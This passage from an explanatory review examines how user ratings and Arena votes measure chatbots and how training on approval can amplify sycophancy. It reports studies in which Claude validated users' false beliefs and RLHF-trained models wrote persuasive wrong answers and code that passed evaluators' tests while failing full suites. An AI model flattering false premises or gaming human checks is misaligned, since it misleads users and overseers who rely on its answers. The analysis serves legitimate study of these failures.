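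Morandi and Viswanathan tested their method on a public collection of answers scored by GPT-4. They treated those scores as the truth and simulated users who rated selectively. The plain average of the simulated ratings was 25 to 43 percentage points off. Versions of the method that inferred the users' rating habits from the data were still 22 to 33 points off, because of the three unknowns. With rough information about how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

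Morandi and Viswanathan say any company can get this information from its own feedback. That seems optimistic, because a log with many thumbs-down could come from a bad chatbot or from users who rate mainly when annoyed, and the company can't tell which without assuming something about its users. They also cite a deployed system with 34 per cent approval and an estimated true quality of 83 per cent. Both figures can be right only if dissatisfied users were nearly ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

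Even a perfect correction would recover only the ratings users would have given if everyone had rated, and those measure perceived quality. A user who was happy with a chatbot's answer and took the wrong dose of a drug because of it would still count as satisfied.

Self-selected ratings can still be informative. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, compared the share of thumbs-up for different work activities with how often the chatbot completed the user's task, as judged by an AI model that read the conversation. The two measures had a correlation above 0.75, and Copilot did worst on both at generating images and analysing data. The researchers still preferred not to rely on the thumbs ratings because of possible selection bias. The comparison is also imperfect because a model that reads only the conversation can mistake a plausible wrong answer for a completed task,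 just as a user can.

That correlation is between averages for whole activities, where differences between individual ratings tend to even out. For single conversations, the correlation is much weaker. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers about 5,000 conversations that users rated after an assistant guided them through a manual task. When annotators judged conversations afterwards, their scores had a correlation of 0.70 with each other but only 0.24 with the users' own ratings. The users may have known something that wasn't in the transcript, such as how the job turned out, or they may have rated carelessly. None of 39 conversation features, including the length of each stage and how much the user talked, strongly predicted the rating.

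### Half a million ratings of Claude

Sharma and colleagues used users' ratings of Claude to find out whether people approve of conversations that may be bad for them. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic and two work elsewhere. The team drew roughly 43,000 rated interactions from each month between October 2024 and October 2025, plus a smaller number from November. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

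The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as ordinary debugging. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the grade was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.

| What may be distorted | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
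|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude validates a questionable belief or leaves a misperception alone | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | The user adopts the false belief or acts on it |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user hands over moral judgement altogether | Often regret or resentment |
| Actions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates decisions in many areas of life | Often regret, for example about a message Claude wrote |

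Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average for all rated conversations. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, so the mix of subjects doesn't account for it, even if people rate conversations about their private lives more generously than those about faulty code.

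The result for beliefs is the most informative of the three because its definition depends largely on what Claude did. Claude's most common distortion of beliefs was to validate what the user already thought, often with words like "CONFIRMED". The other two definitions depend heavily on what the user did. Someone who regularly asks a chatbot whether they are a good person presumably trusts it already, and people who trust a chatbot are likely to rate it well whatever it replies.

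More than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error between mild and moderate changes whether a conversation counts. If such errors were random, they would tend to shrink the measured difference in thumbs-up rates, so the true difference could be larger.

Sharma and colleagues also note that a rating applies to the whole conversation, so a user might have given a thumbs-up for help with a cover letter despite dubious advice earlier on. They add that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. A man who gave Claude a thumbs-up for agreeing that his neighbours were spying on him might also have given one if Claude had gently questioned the idea.

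The experiments with agreeable chatbots help with this second problem because they randomly assigned people to different kinds of answers. Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to answers that took the user's side, even in disputes where outsiders thought the user was wrong. Those trials used artificial chatbots and paid participants, while the Claude data come from real users who were not randomly assigned. Both support the same conclusion, and because their weaknesses differ, together they make it more believable than either would alone. A separate test of one of Anthropic's own preference models had more mixed results.

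The effect on Claude's overall approval rate must have been small. Fewer than 10 per cent of rated interactions in any month had moderate or severe potential. If 5 per cent did, and their approval rate was 10 points higher than that of the rest, they would have raised the overall rate by half a point, too little to notice. In the week of ordinary traffic that the researchers also studied, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs.

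### Satisfied with a false belief

In conversations with signs that a distortion had happened, ratings differed by the type of distortion. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave Claude more thumbs-up than average. When the signs concerned value judgements or actions, the thumbs-up rate was well below average.

People in the second group had often followed Claude's advice, seen it go badly and rated it accordingly. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then come back to say that they regretted it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me". Others had been blocked or rejected, or had made a quarrel worse.

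People in the first group had no such moment. Some had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies or secret surveillance, and a few had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of these beliefs. Most continued to express them. A user who still thinks Claude uncovered a plot has good reason to be grateful, and the more firmly they hold the false belief, the less reason they have to give a thumbs-down.

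The definitions partly account for the split in ratings, however. The researchers couldn't follow users out of the conversation, so they relied on what people typed. They counted "You've opened my eyes" as a sign of a distorted belief, though it is also praise, and "You made me do stupid things" as a sign of a distorted action, though it is also a complaint. It is therefore unsurprising that the first group had higher ratings than the second. The first group also leaves out people who quietly realised that there was no conspiracy, and the second leaves out people who regretted a message but never returned to say so.

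The figure for value judgements also deserves less weight than the others. The researchers found no confirmed case of this kind among 1.5 million ordinary conversations, so the rated sample probably contains few.

Still, the split fits the experiments on known answers, in which people's opinion of a chatbot depended strongly on correctness after they had learned the correct answer, and hardly at all before. A thumbs-down can warn a company about advice that visibly backfires, but users give a thumbs-up to advice that misleads them if they never find out.

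Some of the study's other evidence is much weaker. Sharma and colleagues checked whether topics became more popular among raters in the months when more of the conversations about them had disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. The mental health figure is poor evidence that users are drawn to harmful conversations about their feelings, because there were only about 14 months of data, and any two quantities that rise steadily over a year will be highly correlated even if they are unrelated. The researchers also warn that the result could appear even if users disliked such conversations in every topic.

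### How votes become a ranking

Public voting sites such as Arena avoid some of these problems. The same person judges both answers to the same question, so it doesn't matter whether that person is generous or hard to please, and no model scores lower because it happened to get more coding questions. Hiding the models' names until the vote keeps brand loyalty from influencing it. According to Contrary Research, if visitors vote after seeing the names, their votes don't count towards the ranking.

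Arena puts its Bradley-Terry scores on a scale like the one for chess players. If models i and j have scores Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the predicted chance that i wins a vote is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64 per cent of votes, and a 10-point lead to winning 51.4 per cent. Distinguishing a 10-point lead from a tie with the usual level of confidence would take roughly 4,600 direct votes between the two models. The top models on a leaderboard are often that close, so their order can depend on small chance differences in the votes.

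*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing 0.003 per cent of votes, or 3 in 100,000, can change the top of the ranking if the most influential votes are chosen. This is what one would expect of a near-tie. If one model beat another by 50,001 votes to 49,999, removing three of its wins would reverse the order, and the sensible conclusion would be that the two models are equally popular. The finding is a good reason to ignore the difference between first and second place, but it gives much less reason to doubt the difference between first and fortieth.

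### Careless and dishonest votes

Visitors to a voting site get two free answers whether or not they vote carefully. Some are apathetic and click more or less at random, while others are adversarial and want a particular model to win. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that if such poor-quality votes make up 10 per cent of the total, models can move by up to five places in the ranking.

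Random votes shrink the gaps between models' ratings, while votes cast to help one model raise its rating. Suppose a model would win 60 per cent of genuine votes against a rival. If a tenth of the votes are random, it wins 59 per cent, and its lead shrinks from 70 points to 63. Other leads shrink in much the same way, so the order changes mainly by chance, among models that were already close. But if a tenth of the votes in a model's matches come from people who always vote for it, a model that would otherwise win 50 per cent wins 55 per cent. That adds 35 points, enough to overtake several rivals where ratings are close together.

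People can often recognise a model from its style even when its name is hidden. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, cites research in which attackers worked out which model had written an answer and voted accordingly. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* cites another study, in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. Arena's defences include software that looks for malicious users, a test to keep out bots and a limit on votes from one internet address.

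Careless votes are harder to filter out than rigged ones. A visitor who prefers an answer that most others reject may have clicked at random or may have had different needs. Many pairs of answers are also so similar that even a careful voter has to choose arbitrarily. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking people to give a reason for their vote, which might discourage careless voting. A reason wouldn't prove that the vote was well founded, since participants in the choice-blindness experiment gave fluent reasons for answers they had rejected.

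### Length, layout and citations

Honest voters can also share a bias. If most people are impressed by long answers with headings and bullet points, a company can climb the ranking by making its model write that way. In August 2024 Arena's operators introduced a correction called style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model. With length as the only feature, it looks like this:

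P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ + γ·z))

z = (length of i's answer − length of j's answer) / (sum of both lengths)

The procedure uses all the votes to estimate each model's score, r, together with γ, the effect of length on votes. If one of two equally good models writes answers twice as long as the other's, z is 1/3, and if γ were 0.6, the wordier model would win 55 per cent of votes. Those extra wins would raise its score without the correction, but the procedure attributes them to length and gives the two models equal scores. Arena's version treats headings, bold text and lists in the same way.

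Subtracting the average effect of length penalises longer answers whether they are padded or include a warning or worked example that the user needed. This kind of correction also works only for features that a program can count. Nobody has an agreed way to count flattery or agreement with the user's premise, so a model that wins votes with those keeps its advantage.

Users can easily count an answer's citations, but the worth of a citation depends on whether the page supports the claim. In the more than 24,000 paired conversations that *Search Arena* collected, voters favoured answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones. They also generally preferred citations to community platforms over citations to static encyclopedic sources. That preference could be reasonable when someone wants a restaurant recommendation, but not when they want the date of a treaty.

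A correction that removed the benefit of citations would therefore penalise models that cite properly. Giving credit only for links that support the claim would be better, but someone would have to check the content of each link, and voting was supposed to replace that work.

The same project also compared chatbots with and without web search. On questions that called for a search, chatbots relying only on their training did significantly worse with voters. On everyday questions, having web search didn't hurt and may have helped. So voters do notice when an answer lacks information they wanted, but they have more trouble noticing when a cited source doesn't support the information given.

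### The dispute over Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. An entry named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people assumed this was the model they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users then found the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the ranked version.

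The operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's match-ups so that people could see what voters had chosen, added the downloadable version to the ranking, and promised to update their policies.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds, in the company's defence, that the rules didn't explicitly forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. But the label didn't indicate that the score belonged to a different model from the one available to the public.

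At first it was unclear how much the customisation had contributed to the model's ranking. When the downloadable version was added, Neowin reported that it ranked below rivals that were months old. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. Still, Meta had set out to make a model that voters would like, and that version ranked far above the downloadable one on the same site, with the same kind of voters. If the gain had come from more correct and useful answers, Meta would have had an obvious reason to release that version instead.

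Outsiders could also read the winning answers in the 2,000 match-ups. Readers cannot tell from a leaderboard's scores alone whether voters rewarded an answer's substance or its charm.

### Choosing the best of many private entries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* criticized Chatbot Arena for letting companies test unreleased models privately. It counted as many as 27 from Meta in a single month before Llama 4 came out. If a company tries many versions and publishes only the best result, the published score will be too high.

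Some of the excess is luck. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 5 points. The highest score will then average about 10 points above the true value, which could raise that version a few places in the ranking. The rest comes from selecting for voters' tastes, since if the versions differ in tone or length, the one whose style best suits the site's visitors will win. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of answers, and the company benefits even if it doesn't train on any of the votes.

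The operators called the criticism misleading. They said that their policy was designed to stop companies from reporting only their highest test score, and that the site publishes a score only for the model a company releases. That is a good answer to the first problem if the released model's score comes from fresh votes, because luck in the earlier votes won't carry over to new ones. It doesn't answer the second problem, since a version that won because voters like its style will keep winning after release.

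When LMArena published its revised policy on 27 May 2025, its site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models (LMArena, 2025). The policy describes the site as open to any user who wants to compare models on real tasks. This openness brings in a wide variety of questions that no company could have prepared for, but it also means LMArena can't tell whether voters understood the subject or checked either answer before choosing.

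## Theory of training a model towards approval

Training a model on user ratings can make it less accurate even if users, on average, approve of correct answers far more often than wrong ones.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Users believe a false premise in 30 per cent of prompts. The chatbot can answer each prompt correctly or wrongly, and when the premise is false, the wrong answer agrees with the user.

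| | Approval of the correct answer | Approval of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| User is right (70% of prompts) | 80% | 30% |
| User is wrong (30% of prompts) | 50% | 70% |
| All prompts | 71% | 42% |

The last row is a weighted average. For correct answers it is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71, and for wrong ones 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42. From this 29-point gap, an analyst could reasonably conclude that a thumbs-up is a decent sign of a correct answer.

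A model that always agrees with the user gets more approval than one that is always correct. Its approval rate is 80 per cent when the user is right and 70 per cent when the user is wrong. The user is right 70 per cent of the time, so the agreeing model gets 77 per cent approval overall, but only 70 per cent of its answers are correct. The model that is always correct gets 71 per cent approval.

Users rate correct answers higher on average, but that lead comes from prompts where the user is right. Correct answers to those prompts also agree with the user, so the ratings can't show whether users liked the correctness or the agreement. The two can be separated only when the user's premise is false, and on those prompts users rate agreeing answers higher than correct ones.

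### How training shifts the odds

RLHF pushes a model towards high rewards but penalises it for drifting from its starting point. If training finds the best possible balance between the two, the result follows a standard formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

To use it, multiply each answer's old probability by exp(β × reward), then divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. A higher β means stronger training, with a weaker penalty for drifting. (It equals 1 divided by the penalty weight in the earlier RLHF formula, which confusingly has the same letter.)

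Suppose a model is equally likely to correct a false premise or agree with it, and the rewards are the approval rates from the example, 0.5 for correcting and 0.7 for agreeing. With β = 10, the formula multiplies the probability of correcting by exp(5) and the probability of agreeing by exp(7). The odds of agreeing therefore rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and the model agrees 88 per cent of the time instead of 50.

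Real models can give countless answers to one prompt, with many different rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a rule that covers these cases. Its logic takes four steps:

1. Increase β by a tiny amount δ. Since exp(δr) is about 1 + δr, an answer with reward r gains weight by that factor.
2. The total weight grows by a factor of 1 + δr̄, where r̄ is the model's average reward. After division by the total, each answer's probability has changed by a factor of about 1 + δ(r − r̄).
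3. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for any other. The share of agreeing answers has then changed by δ times the average of A × (r − r̄).
4. That average is, by definition, the covariance of A and r.

So, for each small increase in β,

change in rate of agreement = δ × Cov(A, r)

and the covariance is positive whenever agreeing answers have above-average rewards. If the model currently agrees with probability p, it works out as

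Cov(A, r) = p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of the others)

With p at 50 per cent and a reward gap of 0.2, the covariance is 0.05. With p at 1 per cent and the same gap, the covariance is about 25 times smaller, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

Best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of N answers, has a similar effect. If every answer that agrees with a false premise scores higher than every correct one, the selected answer is correct only when all N are. A model that agrees with a false premise in 10 per cent of its answers would then do so in 34 per cent of selected answers with N = 4, and 81 per cent with N = 16.

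### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The collapse can come after a period of real improvement. Suppose the starting model in the invented example answers 90 per cent of prompts correctly, whether or not the user is right. The exponential formula then gives these results:

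| Strength of training (β) | Approval | Accuracy | Agreement with false premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 68% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 71% | 93% | 17% |
| 10 | 74% | 86% | 45% |
| 20 | 76% | 74% | 86% |
| No limit | 77% | 70% | 100% |

At first, training mostly removes errors that users dislike, because the gap in approval is 50 points when the user is right and only 20 when the user is wrong. Once those errors are nearly gone, the model can gain more approval only by agreeing with false premises. Approval rises with each row of the table, so a company that tracked only approval would see no reason to stop training.

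Reward over-optimisation is the stage at which the reward still rises but the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which the reward stops tracking that quality but the quality keeps improving.

It is unrealistic to demand a measure that nobody could over-optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward unhackable if raising it can never reduce performance on the true goal. It shows that, across all the ways a system could behave, this is possible only if the reward or the goal is constant, and so useless as a guide.

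*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more practical definition. A reward is a reasonable stand-in if it correlates with the true goal for the starting model's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs if optimising that reward makes the model do worse on the true goal than it did at the start. In one of the paper's simulations, average car speed was a good sign of short commutes until the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway entrances, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the drivers behind the blockage waiting indefinitely.

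By this definition, the always-agreeing model in the invented example is a case of reward hacking. Approval rates correlate at about 0.5 with correctness for the starting model, but training lowers accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent. If the starting model had been right only half the time, the same final model would count as an improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a model can't do much worse on the true goal if it stays close to its starting point and the correlation is strong. This is the formal case for a drift penalty, which limits how far the model moves but doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In their chatbot experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true goal. The average score it gave fell from 16.4 to 9.2 when they trained without a penalty, and rose to 16.9 with the best penalty. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022),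 found that for a given amount of drift, adding a penalty didn't measurably improve the true score.

### Too little data or biased data

Over-optimisation can happen even when the raters are perfect. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of raters to judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on those judgements and used these models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers.

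The safe amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the best achievable gain grows with the square root of that logarithm. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. The rule still fitted well when added random errors changed a third of the labels.

The smaller models made mistakes because they were trained on too few comparisons, and more data reduces such mistakes. More data wouldn't help in the invented example, where the actual approval rate is higher for answers that agree with a false premise.

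Extreme errors in the reward are a separate danger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are not rare enough, a model can reach enormous rewards without becoming any more useful, despite the drift penalty. The reward models they measured didn't seem to have this problem. But a modest bias that many users share can do damage without extreme errors, as in the invented example, where no reward is above 0.8.

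### From biased votes to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward for agreement back to the people who compare answers. They assume a reward model with unlimited votes and enough capacity to learn any pattern of scores, so that a systematic preference for agreement has to come from the raters. Every answer to a user with a false belief either endorses the belief or corrects it. Their measure of bias uses only pairs with one answer of each type:

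B = average of log( P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins) )

B is zero if both answers get equal votes in every pair, and about 0.41 if the agreeing answer always gets 60 per cent of the votes. B can be positive even if the raters don't hold the false belief, for instance because the agreeing answer seems kinder. It can also be positive for users on both sides of a political debate, so a company can't remove the bias by collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side.

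Theorem 4 covers votes that fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In that case, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if B is positive, because the gap in average reward equals B. When B is positive, mild training makes the model more sycophantic, by the covariance rule.

Real votes rarely fit a formula exactly, and Theorem 5 allows for that. Let ε be the average error in the vote shares that the reward model predicts for these pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

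gap in average reward ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the term after the minus sign is 0.22. A 60–40 preference for agreement is large enough to guarantee that the reward model favours agreement. With a 55–45 preference, B is only 0.20, so the reward model might or might not favour it.

Training can turn a slim majority into near-unanimity. If the reward gap equals the logarithm of the odds in the vote, the exponential formula becomes

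new odds = old odds × (odds in the vote)^β

With even starting odds and β = 1, the model reproduces the 60–40 split. With β = 10, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model agrees 98 per cent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of people disagree, standard RLHF can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) adds that uneven starting odds also distort the result, so a model can misrepresent raters' preferences even when the reward model has learned them correctly.

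B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of the votes, because lopsided losses count heavily. Suppose 90 per cent of agreeing answers get 60 per cent of the votes, and the other 10 per cent, which endorse something dangerous, get 1 per cent. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of votes overall, but B is −0.09, and very mild training reduces agreement. Stronger training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, which here are the agreeing ones that win, so agreement is back above its starting level once β passes only about 0.1.

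### How often reward models favour agreement

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges one the model has given. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons scored the answers. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

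The correction scored higher on most prompts, so training on those prompts should make a model more accurate. The percentage is uncertain, though, because the two sets of instructions may have produced different tones as well as different content, and the researchers didn't control for tone. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and guessed blue.

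The researchers next grouped the prompts by whether the reward model had scored agreement or correction higher, then applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. This matches the theory, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model both grouped the prompts and selected the answers.

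### Subtracting the reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. If an answer agrees with a false belief, the company subtracts a penalty λ from its reward:

λ = (1/β) × log( average of exp(β × reward) for agreeing answers / the same average for correcting answers )

If this value is negative, λ is zero. This method stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced.

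In the invented example, λ is the gap of 0.2. With the 90 per cent accurate starting model and β = 10, agreement with false premises stays at 10 per cent instead of rising to 45. Compared with uncorrected training, the correction raises accuracy from 86 to 97 per cent and lowers approval from 74 to 72 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent is sycophancy that the starting model already had, which the correction does not remove.

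The formula requires knowing which beliefs are false, and a rating log doesn't contain that information. A cruder penalty on all agreement would work almost as well here, because a correct answer to a user who is right would still lead by 30 points. The company would need to check the facts only for a sample of prompts, to set the size of the penalty. But it would also need software that recognises agreement, even when an answer accepts a premise without comment, and a model trained against such software may learn to agree in ways the software misses. The researchers didn't test their exact correction, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

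They see their results as support for replacing human raters with written rules or AI judges, but that may not be enough. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of an AI judge that followed a constitution, a document of principles. The constitution explicitly discouraged sycophancy, yet the reward model still rewarded it. As a remedy, the researchers barred the fitting procedure from giving positive weight to any behaviour on a list of undesirable ones.

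### When the bias stays small or reverses

In the invented example, the bias disappears if enough misinformed users discover their mistake before rating. Suppose a share v of them do, and then rate like users who were right all along, with 80 per cent approval for the correct answer and 30 per cent for the wrong one. The advantage of agreeing is then

0.2 × (1 − v) − 0.5 × v = 0.2 − 0.7v

which is negative once v passes 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The lay people who judged medical answers effectively checked about 8 per cent of them in Shekar and colleagues' experiment and 53 per cent in Denecke and Gabarron's. Training on approval could therefore push a model towards or away from the truth, depending on how easily users can spot the errors.

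Very good corrections could also reverse the bias. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95 per cent of corrections score 0 and 5 per cent score 3. Mild training increases agreement, because the average correction scores only 0.15. Stronger training, with β above about 1.4, makes the excellent corrections so common that the model corrects users more than it did at the start. This depends on users rating tactful, convincing corrections much higher than agreement.

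Another protection is a starting model that rarely agrees with false claims. With a reward gap of 0.2 and β = 10, a model that starts out agreeing 1 per cent of the time ends up agreeing 7 per cent of the time, while one that starts at 50 per cent ends up at 88. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the stages of training after the first generally make models hold their answers more firmly, which should leave less agreement to amplify. But all the models that had been through those stages were more likely than their predecessors to drop a stated answer when the user objected.

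The theory explains how training on approval can increase sycophancy, but not how much of a model's sycophancy comes from that training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open model families at successive stages of training. Training on preferences increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and most of the sycophancy was already present after the previous stage, in which models learn from example answers. However, other AI models had written many of those examples, and they may have become sycophantic through their own preference training. Some sycophancy may also have little to do with approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when the user and another source in the prompt supported different wrong answers, models agreed with the other source more often.

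The bias may be larger for user ratings than for annotators' votes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, as users do when they rate their own conversations. Someone with a misconception will tend to favour the answer that matches it, and a separate annotator is less likely to share the misconception. The conjecture is plausible but untested.

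Trying to impress users doesn't always lead to agreement, either. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the advertised ones, with no reward for agreement. Suppose a user expects a repair to cost £200 and the chatbot's best estimate is £260. Sources with better evidence tend to depart further from users' expectations, so a weaker chatbot can look better informed by saying £300. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating like this. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, it does best by moving some answers towards what the user expected, perhaps to £230.

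## Laboratory experiments in training on approval

Training on approval works as intended only if correctness rises along with approval, so a useful experiment has to measure both. Researchers train a model on some form of approval, then check its answers against a standard that the training didn't use.

### Persuasive wrong answers

In the much-cited paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models far weaker than today's on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model received a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

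For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched how people check programs. Because people typically wrote two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

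Paid evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For question answering, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer. They could consult the passage, but at several thousand words it was too long to read in that time. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong answers |
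|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. Evaluators can make two kinds of error, approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. If correctness stays the same, a little algebra gives the growth in approved wrong answers, as a share of all answers:

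change in approved wrong answers = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

For programming, approved wrong programs rose by (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, which is practically all the extra approval. With Arena votes, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points of approval. With the other reward model, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while total approval rose by only 6, so evaluators must also have approved fewer right answers. Their judgments there were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

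The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending more time on them and writing more tests. But its wrong programs often passed all the tests they wrote, and its code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests but only 27 per cent of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58 per cent of the full set. On the reading questions, both models invented evidence, but the trained model did so more convincingly, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often.

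In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, which for programs meant passing every test. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. On the reading questions, the explanations became unconvincing because the reward didn't encourage the model to explain itself well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. So rewarding correctness alone can also make answers worse in one respect, since a right answer is less useful to someone who can't see why it is right.

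### A dispute over the missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model was rarely given enough of the story to answer. The training program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o judged that this left out necessary information in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model received none of the story, so it could not check whether an answer was right. Training therefore had little chance of making the answers more accurate and could do little more than make the arguments sound better.

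Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward. They gave the full story to both models, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the original model learned so little, but the choice of model or prompt must also have contributed to the original fall in accuracy.

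The repeat covered only one of the three settings. It had no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the improved model's remaining wrong answers had become more persuasive. For programming, the critics found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain the model. The original programming result has therefore held up better, although the reward used in that experiment only imitated human approval.

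In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers reply that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real people can't check every answer against a long article. They also say that shortening inputs is common in popular training software. Many chatbot users are in the same position as that reward model, such as someone who asks for a summary of a report they haven't read. But the researchers' paper had presented its training as standard practice without mentioning either limitation. The question-answering results are therefore informative about training on judges who can't see the facts, but much less so about RLHF in general.

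The critics don't dispute that training on user feedback can reward misleading answers, and later work supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping assistant before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the price. In some cases the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, in others that it lacked the feature, and in others it had no information either way.

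| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
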